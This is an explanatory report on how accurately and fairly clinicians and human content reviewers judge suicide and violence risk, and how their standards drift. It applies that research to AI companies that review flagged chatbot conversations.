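Clinicians did somewhat better at predicting violence in a study of two English services for people with early signs of psychosis. Whiting, Mallett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis*, checked the notes of 1,145 first assessments to see whether the clinician had identified a risk of violence. They then searched police and health records and found that 131 people (11%) had been violent in the 12 months after their assessment.

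The clinicians had identified a risk in 167 people, 31% of whom became violent. That is nearly three times the overall rate, a bigger improvement than in the self-harm research. The clinicians' specificity was 89%, but their sensitivity was 40%, meaning they missed 79 of the 131 people who became violent. They also recorded a risk in only about half of the people with a previous violent offense.

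Whiting and colleagues compared the clinicians with OxMIV, a tool that calculates a person's risk from 16 facts such as age, previous violent crime and drug misuse. With a cut-off at 10% risk, the tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 66%, and it labeled roughly 440 people as at increased risk. Compared with the clinicians, it found about 41 more people who became violent but wrongly labeled about 230 more who didn't.

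Most of the difference between the tool and the clinicians appears to come from the tool's less strict threshold, rather than from a better ability to distinguish high-risk people from low-risk people. The tool's AUC was 0.75. If its scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, raising the cut-off until its specificity matched the clinicians' would give a sensitivity of about 39%, almost exactly theirs. A tool still has one clear advantage, because a service can choose the cut-off to suit the action it is considering. Whiting and colleagues calculated that using the tool would bring more net benefit than relying on the clinicians' judgments.

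### AI language models

Bentley and colleagues used statistical models that work on fixed answers. Language models could read a whole conversation, but most research on them has not yet checked predictions against later events. The scoping review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* covers only five studies of prognosis, several of which used vignettes.

The most relevant of the five gave GPT-4 and senior clinicians the text that patients of an American online mental health service had written when they joined. Both tried to identify patients who had suicidal thoughts with a plan, or who would develop them. GPT-4 performed about as well as the clinicians. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how a 2026 model would compare.

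Other researchers grade language models against experts' ratings, as in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*. Such a test measures agreement, so a model could pass it by repeating the experts' mistakes. *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction* (Levy, Levis and colleagues, 2026) compared several language models on veterans' clinical notes. No published study seems to have compared clinicians' judgments with a current language model's and then followed the patients to see which were right.

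### Rare events

As the review-queue example showed, even a good judge has a low positive predictive value when danger is rare. But rarity can't explain all of the clinicians' errors. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which patients would injure themselves after treatment, and about half of the patients with known outcomes did. The clinicians' predictions were only moderately accurate, with 63% correct and an AUC of 0.65.

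Measuring accuracy for rare events also takes a very large study. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites research in which clinicians predicted suicide attempts fairly well (AUC 0.73) but deaths no better than chance (0.55). The 95% confidence interval for deaths ran from 0.36 to 0.73, so the clinicians could have done worse than chance or as well as they did for attempts. An AI company would have the same difficulty. Even at the 30-day suicide rate of the veterans who had made direct preparations, it would need to follow about 9,500 cases to observe 20 deaths.

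### Interventions that change the outcome

Suppose a clinician rates 100 patients as high risk, and 40 of them would attempt suicide without treatment. The hospital treats all 100 and prevents half of those attempts. A researcher who counts the remaining 20 will conclude that the clinician was right 20% of the time rather than 40%, and more effective treatment would make this error larger.

Woodford and colleagues estimated how much treatment could have lowered the measured accuracy of self-harm predictions. In the trials they cite, the most effective therapy cut repeat self-harm by about 10 percentage points, from 41% to 31%, but the average across all types of therapy was only 2.5 points. Many patients also never attend the care hospitals offer them. Even if every high-risk patient had received the best therapy, about 32% of high-risk ratings would have proved right without it, instead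 of 22%. By a similar calculation, sensitivity would rise from 31% to about 40%, so the clinicians would still have missed most cases.

Nock and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking clinicians how likely a suicide attempt would be if the patient went untreated. This makes the question clearer, but nobody can check the answer for a patient who then receives treatment. Clinicians often recommended a hospital stay for the patients they rated at highest risk. The researchers thought the resulting bias might be slight, because hospital stays have not clearly been shown to prevent suicide.

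These arguments work for outcomes over months but are less convincing for emergencies. If a counselor sends an ambulance during an attempt and the person survives, their survival isn't evidence that the counselor was wrong. Similarly, if a parent reads an alert and sits up all night with their child, the fact that the child comes to no harm doesn't show that the alert was mistaken. The more quickly and effectively a company acts on its reviewers' decisions, the less it can learn about the accuracy of those decisions by counting later harm among the people it acted on.

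Dismissed cases are more informative because nobody intervened as a result of the review. If a user dies a day after a reviewer dismissed the conversation, the company has strong evidence of a missed case, provided it learns of the death.

### Months or hours

Most of the evaluations that Woodford and colleagues pooled followed patients for six months to two years, and the shortest lasted one month. But a reviewer deciding whether to wake a parent has to judge the risk over the next few hours or days.

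Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, argue that predictions of suicide get worse over shorter periods. They modeled patients recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, using a predictor with a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%. For each correctly predicted suicide, there would be about 77 false positives over a year, 220 over a month, 660 over a week and 4,600 over a day. The ratio rises because fewer patients die by suicide in a shorter period, but the predictor labels just as many as high risk.

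The arithmetic is right, but the model's results depend on sensitivity and specificity staying the same for every period. The sensitivity and specificity figures come from studies that followed patients for an average of more than five years. A past attempt might be more predictive over the next five years than over a single night, while a goodbye message might be more predictive over a single night. Clinicians in Nock and colleagues' study had a slightly higher AUC for one month than for six, though the difference could be due to chance.

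More frequent information may also help. According to Harvard FAS's *Harvard study predicts most suicide attempts a week in advance* (2026), a team led by Nock surveyed high-risk adults and adolescents on their smartphones and forecast 75% of suicide attempts in the week before they happened. That figure is a sensitivity, which doesn't account for false alarms, but it suggests that clinicians' poor results partly reflect how little they can learn from one meeting. A chatbot that somebody talks to every day could provide similarly frequent information, but a reviewer who sees only one flagged exchange wouldn't have it.

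Scoring reviewers day by day is also harsh. If a user would have attempted suicide in three weeks, an alert today counts as a false positive on a one-day test, even though the user's family would probably not consider it a mistake.

### The dispute over risk categories

Results like these have convinced many researchers that clinicians should stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. Ryan, Large and two colleagues wrote in 2010 that such sorting "has no useful role to play as a guide to clinical decision-making". A later meta-analysis by Large and colleagues combined 37 studies of psychiatric patients. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of patients in the high-risk groups died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. About 44% of the deaths were outside the high-risk groups.

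The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, now tells clinicians not to use these categories to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who receives treatment or who goes home. Hospitals have been slow to follow such advice. Woodford and colleagues cite a survey of 32 British hospitals, many of which used risk forms they had written themselves and never validated.

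Critics worry that the labels can harm patients. A patient labelled low-risk can be left without follow-up, although many of the people who die by suicide had that label. A high-risk label can lead a hospital to restrict a patient's freedom or postpone their trauma treatment, although about 95% of people with that label will not die by suicide.

Defenders of risk assessment point to a sixfold difference in risk in the same data. *Evidence-Based Pharmacologic Approaches to Reducing Suicide Risk* (Moutier and Zisook, 2026) recommends a hospital stay or closer monitoring when a patient has suicidal intent, a plan or other high-risk features. *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry* (Fazel, 2026) argues that reliable risk estimates could help clinicians decide how often to see a patient and how to plan for their safety. A clinician can also act on what a structured assessment finds, such as heavy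 drinking or a recent breakup, even if the final score predicts poorly.

A structured checklist won't necessarily predict risk better than a clinician's impression. *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items* followed 483 episodes of self-harm at five hospitals and built a new scale from the best items of several old ones. The new scale had an AUC of 0.56, and no single item predicted repeat self-harm better than the clinicians' ratings.

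The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Critics still want clinicians to talk to patients about suicide in detail. Nock and colleagues, who favor prediction, say that even the lowest-risk patients in their emergency department were at enough risk to justify inexpensive help such as a safety plan, so clinicians don't need a prediction to decide who gets one. They would use predictions to target expensive measures such as hospital stays. The two sides mainly disagree about this use, because critics think a hospital stay, especially a forced one, does too much harm to be based on a prediction that is usually wrong.

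Critics have proposed three replacements, which Teismann and colleagues want to combine:

- **Needs.** The clinician asks what caused the crisis and what would make the patient safer. This guides treatment but gives no rule for when to intervene.
- **Severity.** The clinician describes the suicidal thoughts, intent and preparations that are already present, and responds in proportion. Most severely suicidal patients will still survive, so some of the old problem remains.
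- **Capacity.** The clinician overrides a patient's wishes only if the patient can't make their own decisions. Clinicians often find this hard to judge in someone who feels hopeless.

When an Australian mental health service replaced risk categories with a mix of the needs and severity approaches, 35% fewer patients returned after another suicide attempt. The result is promising, though other changes at the service could have contributed.

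### When the answer has to be yes or no

A reviewer who can only escalate or dismiss a flag is already sorting users into two risk categories. NICE wrote its guidance for hospitals, but a company that took the critics seriously would offer support inside the chat to everyone whose conversation raised a flag, whatever the reviewer decided. It would also avoid treating a dismissal as a finding that the user is safe. Teismann and colleagues cite research in which more than half of people with suicidal thoughts or behavior had not told anyone.

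Of the three replacements, severity suits reviewers best because it relies on facts they can check, such as a stated intent to die. Reviewers would struggle to judge from a transcript what a user needs or whether the user can make their own decisions. To assess severity, a reviewer considers what the person has said and done rather than predicting whether they will attempt suicide. A company that escalates on those grounds is making a value judgment that a serious and plausible threat deserves a response, even though most of these people would have survived anyway.

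Defenders of prediction would start from the costs of each mistake. Suppose a company would accept up to $r$ needless alerts to avoid one missed case. It should then escalate whenever the probability of danger is higher than

$$p^* = \frac{1}{1 + r}$$

The threshold is 10% when $r = 9$ and 20% when $r = 4$. Whiting and colleagues used the same reasoning to compare their tool with clinicians. A message to a trusted friend does less harm than a police visit, so it should have a higher $r$ and a lower threshold.

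In the earlier example, 8.3% of flagged cases were truly dangerous. A company that would accept 19 needless messages to avoid one missed case should escalate any case with more than a 5% chance of danger. After the reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has dismissed a case, the remaining chance is about 2%, so the dismissal is justified. If the reviewer is only as accurate as the clinicians Woodford and colleagues studied, the remaining chance is nearly 7%. The company would then do better, by its own standard, to skip the review and send an alert for every flag.

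## Bias in judgments of danger

Bias is error in a consistent direction. When several people judge the same case, their random errors tend to cancel out, but a bias they all share does not.

Suppose reviewers estimate the chance that a user is in danger. Their estimates are too low by $b$ percentage points on average, and individual estimates scatter around that average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If $n$ reviewers judge the case independently, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their combined average is

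$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 10$ and $\sigma = 20$, one reviewer is typically off by 22 points, the average of four by 14, and the average of sixteen by 11. More reviewers can't bring the error below 10. If training cut the scatter to 2 points, the reviewers would agree almost perfectly but still be 10 points too low.

Gale, Hawley and colleagues (2016), in *Perception of Suicide Risk in Mental Health Professionals*, looked for a shared bias of this kind. They gave 400 British doctors, nurses and social workers a vignette about a young man with a long-term mental illness. They had invented the case and left out strong warning signs such as suicidal thoughts, but they told participants it came from a set of 20 similar cases, 10 of which had ended in suicide. Fifty-eight percent of participants judged that the man had died by suicide, and 46% of all participants said they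 were at least 80% sure of their answer.

Men chose suicide more often than women (67% against 52%). Doctors also chose it more often than nurses and social workers, and the paper reports the difference between professions as highly significant. The published counts don't support that, because they give a p-value of about 0.16.

It's debatable whether the 58% is an error, because if the odds really were even, either answer was equally likely to be right. But the result suggests that professionals lean toward seeing danger when they have little evidence, and reviewers will have little evidence in many flagged conversations.

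### The person being judged

The cleanest way to find this kind of bias is to change one feature of a case and keep the rest the same. In a University of Washington dissertation, *An Experimental Investigation of Factors that Influence Clinicians' Decisions*, Coyle (2020) did this with 155 clinicians, who each read four vignettes about suicidal patients. Coyle randomized whether a patient had a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable relationships, and whether the patient had been in a psychiatric hospital before.

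Neither the diagnosis of borderline personality disorder nor the hospital history had a detectable effect on Coyle's clinicians, who recommended hospital in 51% of cases overall. There was good reason to expect an effect, since *Threats to Objectivity in Risk Assessment for Individuals with Borderline Personality Disorder* argues that the label has negative connotations that bias clinicians, especially when they assess the risk of violence.

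The study was too small to rule out a moderate bias. If clinicians would send 50% of patients without a hospital history to hospital, the results are compatible with their sending anywhere from 46% to 68% of patients with such a history. The vignettes also described the patients' suicidal thoughts and plans in some detail. In *How clinicians incorporate suicide risk factors into suicide risk assessment*, Picard and Rosenfeld found that plans and intent strongly affected crisis clinicians' ratings, so a label may matter more when a reviewer doesn't have those facts.

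Hunt, Wilson and colleagues (2018) varied gender in the same way in *The Impact of Caller Gender on Telephone Crisis-Helpline Workers' Interpretation of Suicidality*. They asked Australian crisis-line workers to rate a caller who showed signs of suicide risk but never mentioned suicide. Every worker read the case twice, once about "Jack" and once about "Jill".

| Order of the vignettes | Rated Jack high-risk | Rated Jill high-risk |
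| --- | --- | --- |
| Jack first | 59% | 47% |
| Jill first | 57% | 44% |

The researchers found no significant difference and concluded that workers saw similar risk in both callers. That conclusion seems too reassuring, because the groups were small and the gap was 12 or 13 points whichever caller workers read about first. Workers who read about Jack first also linked their risk ratings more closely to plans for active intervention.

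Even if the gap is real, it may not be a bias. Australian men die by suicide at three times the rate of women, so a worker who knew nothing else could reasonably worry more about Jack. But women are overrepresented in suicide attempts, so a worker at a service that wants to prevent attempts could reasonably worry more about Jill. A company has to decide which outcome it wants reviewers to predict before it can call a difference in how they judge men and women an error.

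Experiments on race are scarcer. In *The Impact of Patients' Race on Clinical Judgement*, a conference poster by Bhise, Wei and colleagues, 100 clinicians each interviewed a virtual patient called Noah, who had severe suicidal thoughts. Noah was Black for 54 clinicians and White for 46, and gave the same answers to diagnostic questions. Clinicians wrote more about suicide in their summaries of the White patient. This is suggestive, but the researchers compared eight kinds of content and found a difference in only one, and they counted mentions of suicide rather than comparing ratings of risk.

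An experiment with New Zealand medical students shows how an average can hide individual bias. The students read the same cases, with the patient described as either Māori or of European descent. According to *Ethnic bias amongst medical students in Aotearoa/New Zealand*, average answers barely differed by the patient's ethnicity, but in the mental health case, students who openly preferred New Zealand Europeans rated the Māori patient's account as less reliable. A review team could similarly look fair overall while a few of its members discounted what some users wrote.

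### Race in real decisions

Records of real patients show larger gaps, and their direction depends on the decision. *Correlates of suicide risk among Black and White adults* studied Americans with behavioral health disorders and recent criminal justice involvement, and found that clinicians rated Black clients at lower suicide risk than White clients. Another American study, described by Psychiatric News (2022), found that non-Black preadolescents were three times as likely as Black preadolescents to enter inpatient psychiatric care.

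Part of that gap could reflect differences in what the children reported. Among preadolescents, 33% of Black children reported recent thoughts of killing themselves, compared with 43% to 47% of children in the other groups. But Black children who reported suicidal thoughts were less likely to be admitted to hospital than other children who reported them. Black children may also have had reason not to disclose such thoughts, since police had brought 35% of them to the emergency department, compared with 12% of White children.

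Racial gaps in care do not always disadvantage Black patients. *Suicide Prevention Among People of Different Races and Ethnicities* (2025) covers 4.7 million outpatient visits in six American health systems. Black patients were somewhat less likely than others to be screened for suicidal thoughts, but more likely than White patients to receive a full risk assessment and a preventive intervention.

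Studies usually find that Black patients face more involuntary treatment. *Ethnic inequalities and pathways to care in psychosis in England* pooled 33 estimates and found that Black patients with psychosis had about three times the odds of compulsory admission that White patients had. *Disparities in Mental Health Care* summarizes a study of one American inpatient unit, where Black and multiracial patients were more likely to arrive involuntarily, even after adjustment for other differences. The hospital was no more likely to petition a court to keep them, so the gap there arose before or at admission.

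The most detailed evidence on violence comes from a psychiatric hospital in Toronto, where nurses rated patients' risk of violence or aggression over the next 24 hours. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared the ratings with what happened during 12,650 stays. The ratings matched the outcome in 76% of cases but were much less accurate for Black patients, according to *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (Psychiatric News, 2024).

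Dharma and colleagues focused on patients whom staff rated high-risk but who did not become violent. Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than White patients to be in this group. These differences shrank or were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as diagnosis, housing and how the patient had arrived. Patients brought in by police were still 2.14 times as likely to be in the group as those who came on their own.

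Even if the nurses judged the police escort and the diagnosis, and not race, they could still pass on bias from the police. If police bring in Black patients more readily for the same behavior, nurses who treat the escort as a danger sign will overrate the danger of Black patients more often. Adjusting for the escort would then shrink the racial gap in the statistics, but Black patients would still get more of the mistaken ratings. Sreenivasan, DiCiro and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Systemic Bias in Violence Risk Assessment*, raise a similar problem with criminal records, which can make people from heavily policed groups look more dangerous than they are. An AI company's reviewers could make the same mistake if they treated earlier flags on an account as evidence without checking whether those flags were right.

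### Why unequal rates don't prove bias

A company might check for bias by comparing how often its reviewers escalate cases from different groups. This check can fail in both directions. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 flagged conversations in each of three languages:

| Language | Truly dangerous | Dangerous cases escalated | Harmless cases escalated | Total escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
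| English | 100 | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Spanish | 50 | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| French | 100 | 50 | 120 | 170 |

The reviewers are equally accurate in Spanish and English, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both. They escalate fewer Spanish conversations because fewer are dangerous, although the totals make Spanish speakers look neglected. The reviewers do worse in French, where they miss half of the dangerous cases and raise more false alarms, yet they escalate as many conversations as in English.

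The share of escalations that prove right is no better as a test. It is 47% in English and 30% in Spanish only because the base rates differ. Differing base rates complicate the Toronto result too, because a group that truly has more violent incidents may also have more high-risk ratings that are not followed by an incident. As with self-harm, a rating can be right even if nothing happens, because staff who expect violence may prevent it.

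A fair comparison needs sensitivity and specificity for each group. The unequal rates in the hospital studies are a good reason to look for bias, but the experiments that vary one feature are better at showing it.

### The reviewer

Most research on how reviewers' own characteristics affect their judgments compares different reviewers' ratings of a single case. Berman and colleagues gave 333 clinicians two vignettes and, in one of them, randomly varied four facts about the patient. Only one of those facts detectably changed the ratings, and a previous suicide attempt had no detectable effect. The clinicians' relationship status and religiosity predicted the ratings. More religious clinicians, men, and clinicians with larger caseloads were also more likely to recommend hospital for the woman in one of the vignettes.

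Nobody knows why a clinician's religiosity or relationship status should matter, and some of these associations may be flukes because the researchers tested many characteristics. Later work has been inconsistent. *Clinical decision making regarding suicide risk* found that clinicians gave higher ratings to a patient from a different age group, and there were hints of the same pattern for gender in two of the vignette studies. Coyle tested for the gender pattern and did not find it.

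Coyle's strongest result was that differences between clinicians accounted for 33% of the variation in hospital decisions. The study with actors playing Karolina and Margaret found no sign that some participants were more cautious in general, but it had only two patients and fewer participants than Coyle's. Coyle's result suggests that general caution does vary from person to person, so a company could reduce disagreement somewhat by identifying its strictest and most lenient reviewers.

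In Coyle's final statistical model, medical doctors were more likely than other clinicians to recommend hospitalization, and so were clinicians who viewed hospitalization favorably. Many other associations did not remain in that model, including those with the clinician's gender and with whether the clinician had ever lost a patient to suicide.

These vignettes have no correct answer, so we can't tell whether the doctors were too cautious or the others too relaxed. But if two professions consistently give different answers about the same patients, at least one is biased.

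The same problem arises with annotators, the people who label text for AI research. Their work is closer to that of reviewers because they only read. Their backgrounds vary. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), five computer scientists, four of them undergraduates, labeled suicide risk in posts using criteria that psychology experts had validated. *From Pre-trained Models to Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI in psychology, attributes some of the differences between labels to annotators' professions and their own experience of mental illness. It also warns that a majority vote can turn the biases of the largest group of annotators into the official answer.

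*Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) provides an example of directional error. A human annotator found symptoms of depression in 74 of 150 tweets, and a language model found them in 38. One of the researchers then settled every disagreement, which brought the final count to 50. If that researcher was right, the annotator found symptoms too often and the model too rarely. But the final labels also depend on one person's judgment and may be biased too.

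### Pressure from the situation

The small amount of direct evidence doesn't show that fear of blame makes clinicians escalate more. Many people expect it to, because a clinician who misses a suicide may face a lawsuit, while one who sends a patient to hospital unnecessarily seldom does. In an experiment that Coyle reviews, clinicians reminded of the legal consequences of failing to act on suicide risk gave lower risk ratings than those who weren't, and the two groups' hospital decisions did not detectably differ.

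Perhaps some of them were reluctant to state a high risk that would oblige them to act. Clinicians in Coyle's study who worried more about liability were also less likely to recommend hospitalization, but this association did not persist in the final model. Neither study recreated the pressure on a reviewer whose company is being sued over a missed case, so the expectation could still be right.

Fear of blame can also shape an organization's rules. Some hospitals have refused to discharge any patient who admits to feeling suicidal, which protects the hospital in theory but gives patients a reason to lie. Users might likewise learn to hide suicidal feelings if a rule sends an alert after any mention of suicide.

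Shortages should push in the other direction. If a hospital has one free bed, its staff have a reason to judge all but one patient safe enough to go home. The vignette studies didn't test this, and caseload is a poor substitute for it. In Coyle's study, the average risk rating was 43 out of 100 among clinicians with five or fewer patients, 62 among those with 11 to 15, and 40 among those with more than 20, so ratings didn't rise or fall steadily with caseload.

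A shortage of hospital beds can justify a stricter rule for admission, but it doesn't reduce a patient's risk of suicide. A company with too few reviewers has the same problem if tired staff begin to dismiss cases they would otherwise escalate. If reviewers had to rate the danger before choosing an action, the company could at least see whether the ratings themselves fall when the queue gets long.

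The best experimental evidence here concerns *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once you know it happened. Researchers gave 235 American psychiatrists two invented cases. In one, an emergency psychiatrist sent home a man with suicidal thoughts and arranged a follow-up a week later. In the other, a hospital released a patient who had arrived with thoughts of killing someone. Half of the psychiatrists learned in advance that the first man had killed himself two days later and that the second had killed a man after five days.

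All the psychiatrists received the same medical details and were told to use only the information in the chart. Those who knew the outcomes still rated both patients' risk at release as significantly higher than those who did not. They were not significantly more likely to call the care negligent. But only 24% of the psychiatrists who presumably received the invitation took part, and they had much less at stake than a real investigator.

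A second experiment, with 95 mental health professionals from several countries, found that those who knew the outcome were more likely to say they would have predicted it. So when a company investigates a death, it will probably overestimate how obvious the danger was to the reviewer. If it punishes the reviewer on that basis, other reviewers have a reason to escalate more messages, even though they have learned nothing new about which ones are dangerous.

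### The same message in different words

Suppose three users write to a chatbot late at night:

- "I'm about to be done with everything. Nobody is going to miss me."
- "I'm finna be done with everything. Ain't nobody gon miss me."
- "lol cancel my dentist, won't be needing the teeth"

The first two messages mean the same thing. In African American English, "finna" means "about to", and it is the only word in the message that hints at timing. A reviewer in another country who doesn't know the word could miss that the danger sounds imminent. The same reviewer might also see danger in "I'm dead", which many young people write when something is funny.

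If those two mistakes were equally common, the reviewer would escalate dialect speakers at the normal rate but be wrong about them more often, much as with the French conversations in the table. No published experiment seems to have given reviewers the same self-harm message in two dialects, so nobody knows how large the effect is.

The joke is harder to judge because its literal meaning is clear. The user may be hinting at something too painful to say directly, or may just hate going to the dentist. A reviewer who grew up with gallows humor might dismiss the joke, and one who finds jokes about death shocking might escalate it, but neither reaction is evidence about the user.

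Earlier messages are more useful. Suppose the user has spent the past hour describing a breakup and saying goodbye to friends. The reviewer estimates a 20% chance of danger if the user had made a plain statement in that context, and 8% given the joke. A company with the 5% threshold from the earlier example should escalate in either case, so the humor can be real evidence of lower risk without changing the decision.

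Research on such jokes has only recently begun. *FigSIM* (2026) is a collection of memes about suicide, labeled for severity and figurative language. Four annotators first worked through two practice rounds of 50 memes and met regularly to resolve their differences. Then one annotator from psychology and one from computing judged each meme separately, and a third person settled disagreements. If specialists need that much preparation, a company shouldn't rely on a reviewer's first reaction to a joke.

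Matching reviewers to users' backgrounds would help with words like "finna", but it wouldn't remove all disagreement. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that members of the same community disagree about slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotators, cites evidence that moral values affect judgments of offensive language more than geographic or cultural background does. Judging danger differs from judging offense, but two reviewers from the same town could still read the dentist joke differently.

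### Attempts to reduce bias

Training is the most common proposal for reducing bias. *A Brief Online Implicit Bias Intervention for School Mental Health Clinicians* concerns a short course on *implicit bias*, meaning automatic attitudes that may conflict with a person's stated beliefs. Reviews of earlier research have linked such attitudes among health workers to differences in care. This link doesn't show that a course will change decisions, and some research suggests that targeting implicit bias directly may not work.

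Crisis lines have tried a more specific kind of training. The workers who rated Jack and Jill had learned to ask every caller about suicide and to set aside assumptions about high-risk groups. Hunt and colleagues credit this training for the similar ratings. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the ratings were less similar than their conclusion suggests.

The hindsight experiment suggests that telling people to ignore something isn't enough. Members of a professional association for forensic psychiatrists, who often review other doctors' cases, showed no significant hindsight bias in that study. Their experience may have protected them. However, members who didn't know the outcomes already gave higher risk ratings than other psychiatrists, which left less room for hindsight to raise them. Hiding the outcome from whoever reviews a past decision is simpler and doesn't depend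 on self-control.

Berman and colleagues suggested a *cognitive forcing strategy*, a step that makes clinicians check their reasoning before they decide. For example, a reviewer might have to write down one reason their first impression could be wrong. The idea is sensible, but their study did not test it.

A structured form doesn't fully solve the problem either. The Toronto nurses used one that covers signs such as irritability and impulsivity, and their ratings were still less accurate for some groups. A form can also add bias if it scores people on something that reflects unequal treatment, such as a criminal record.

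Companies may be most tempted by *calibration*, in which reviewers practice on the same cases and discuss their answers until they agree. This can correct misunderstandings, such as of an unfamiliar word, but it can also teach everyone the preferences of whoever leads the session. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim wrote a scale for suicide risk and labeled 516 posts with it. Two psychiatrists then checked the labels' reliability using only the written instructions. They had no practice round because the researchers thought calibration would pull them toward Kim's personal interpretation of the scale. A company that trains its whole team on one expert's decisions could get excellent agreement while spreading that expert's biases to every reviewer.

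## How reviewers' standards drift

A reviewer can have the same bias for years. With drift, the standard itself changes, and it can become stricter or looser.

Several other things look like drift. A reviewer who gives the same case two different answers may just be inconsistent, like many of the psychotherapists who rated the same vignettes two weeks apart. Random changes go in both directions and mostly cancel out over many cases, whereas drift moves the average. A company can also change the standard on purpose, as OpenAI did when it loosened its criteria for contacting the police. The cases can change too. If a frightening news story brings in more distressed users, reviewers will escalate more conversations even if they apply the same standard.

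### When clear cases become rare

People tend to widen a category when they stop seeing clear examples of it. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues demonstrated this in seven experiments with Harvard students (*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, 2018). In the first, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colors from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Initially, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, that share then fell in steps to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half hardly changed their answers.

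Two of the other experiments are closer to a reviewer's job. In one, 48 students looked at computer-generated faces and judged whether each person was a threat. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposed studies. When the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

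The effect was hard to prevent. Students still changed their standard after the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer. Asking students to answer consistently didn't stop it, even with a $10 bonus for the five most consistent. The bonus may have helped a little. Compared with students who got neither the request nor the bonus, the estimated shift was about 30% smaller for those who got both, but larger for those who got only the request.

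The participants were students who made hundreds of quick decisions in one session, and nobody knows whether the same change would last for months. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* reports a similar widening in what people count as mental illness, but the effects were small.

### When people miss rare targets

Research on visual search usually finds the opposite. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target among other objects. People missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible to missing more targets when targets are rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

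Psychologists call the amount of evidence someone needs before saying "yes" their *criterion*, and they measure it separately from the person's ability to tell targets from everything else. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that searchers' criteria became much stricter when targets were rare (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets apart did not detectably change. The true shift is probably smaller. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias, and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

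People also give up searching sooner when targets are rare. A reviewer who has read 50 long, harmless transcripts in a row may therefore start to skim the next one.

### Why the two effects go in opposite directions

Levari and Wolfe later studied this puzzle together in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). Fifty-one people judged blue and purple dots, with and without feedback, as the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%. They became stricter about what counted as blue when the computer showed them after each dot whether they were right, and looser when it didn't.

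The researchers think people watch different things in the two conditions. Without feedback, people notice that they are saying "blue" less often and can't tell whether they are missing some, so they start saying it more. With feedback, they learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, so they say it less.

People seem to shift toward a looser standard less consistently outside simple laboratory tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which withholding feedback prevented people from becoming stricter but did not reliably make them looser. Expertise may also matter. In *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were stricter when fractures were rare, while novices were looser.

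AI companies' reviewers probably rarely learn what happened to a user, so this evidence suggests they will either keep their standard or slowly widen it. But the feedback they do get may be lopsided. A parent who receives a needless alert can complain, whereas a family may never learn that a reviewer dismissed a conversation. If complaints are the main feedback, they could make reviewers stricter about what counts as a risk, while a lawsuit over a death could make them less strict. Caruso and colleagues cite an experiment with mammograms in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer.

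New reviewers may be especially likely to drift. If half of the practice cases in training are dangerous but only 8% of the real queue is, dangerous cases will suddenly become rarer in a reviewer's first week, much as the target dots did in the dot experiments. Feedback during training could also have a lasting effect, since people in Lyu and colleagues' study who started with feedback kept their stricter standard after the feedback stopped.

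### The effect of the previous case

A message can also seem more or less serious depending on the one before it. "I'm so tired of everything" may look harmless right after an explicit threat and alarming after 40 requests for help with algebra. Levari and colleagues cite earlier research on such contrasts in judgments of how serious a crime is, and on the gambler's fallacy among asylum judges and loan officers, who may expect the next case to differ from the last. Both tendencies would make a reviewer less likely to escalate a case right after escalating another.

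Earlier cases can also have a longer-lasting influence. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the frequency of disease and the feedback in one set of images affected decisions about the next set.

If cases arrive in random order, the effect of the previous case mostly adds noise. But if software sorts the queue with the most serious cases first, nearly every case follows a more serious one, and contrast would make the whole queue look milder. A company that introduced such sorting could change its reviewers' decisions without changing its policy.

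### Fatigue and distressing work

*Decision fatigue* is a growing preference for mentally easier choices during a long stretch of work without a break. *Lengthy Shifts and Decision Fatigue in Out‐of‐Hours Primary Care* cites evidence that this fatigue makes nurses more cautious, so they more often arrange for callers to see another health professional.

A much larger and more careful test didn't find the effect. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* covers 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgent each caller's problem was. The researchers had their analysis plan accepted before they could see the data, so they could not choose whichever method gave the most interesting answer. This is good evidence against a large effect in ordinary telephone triage, but few of those calls would have resembled a queue of messages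 about suicide and violence.

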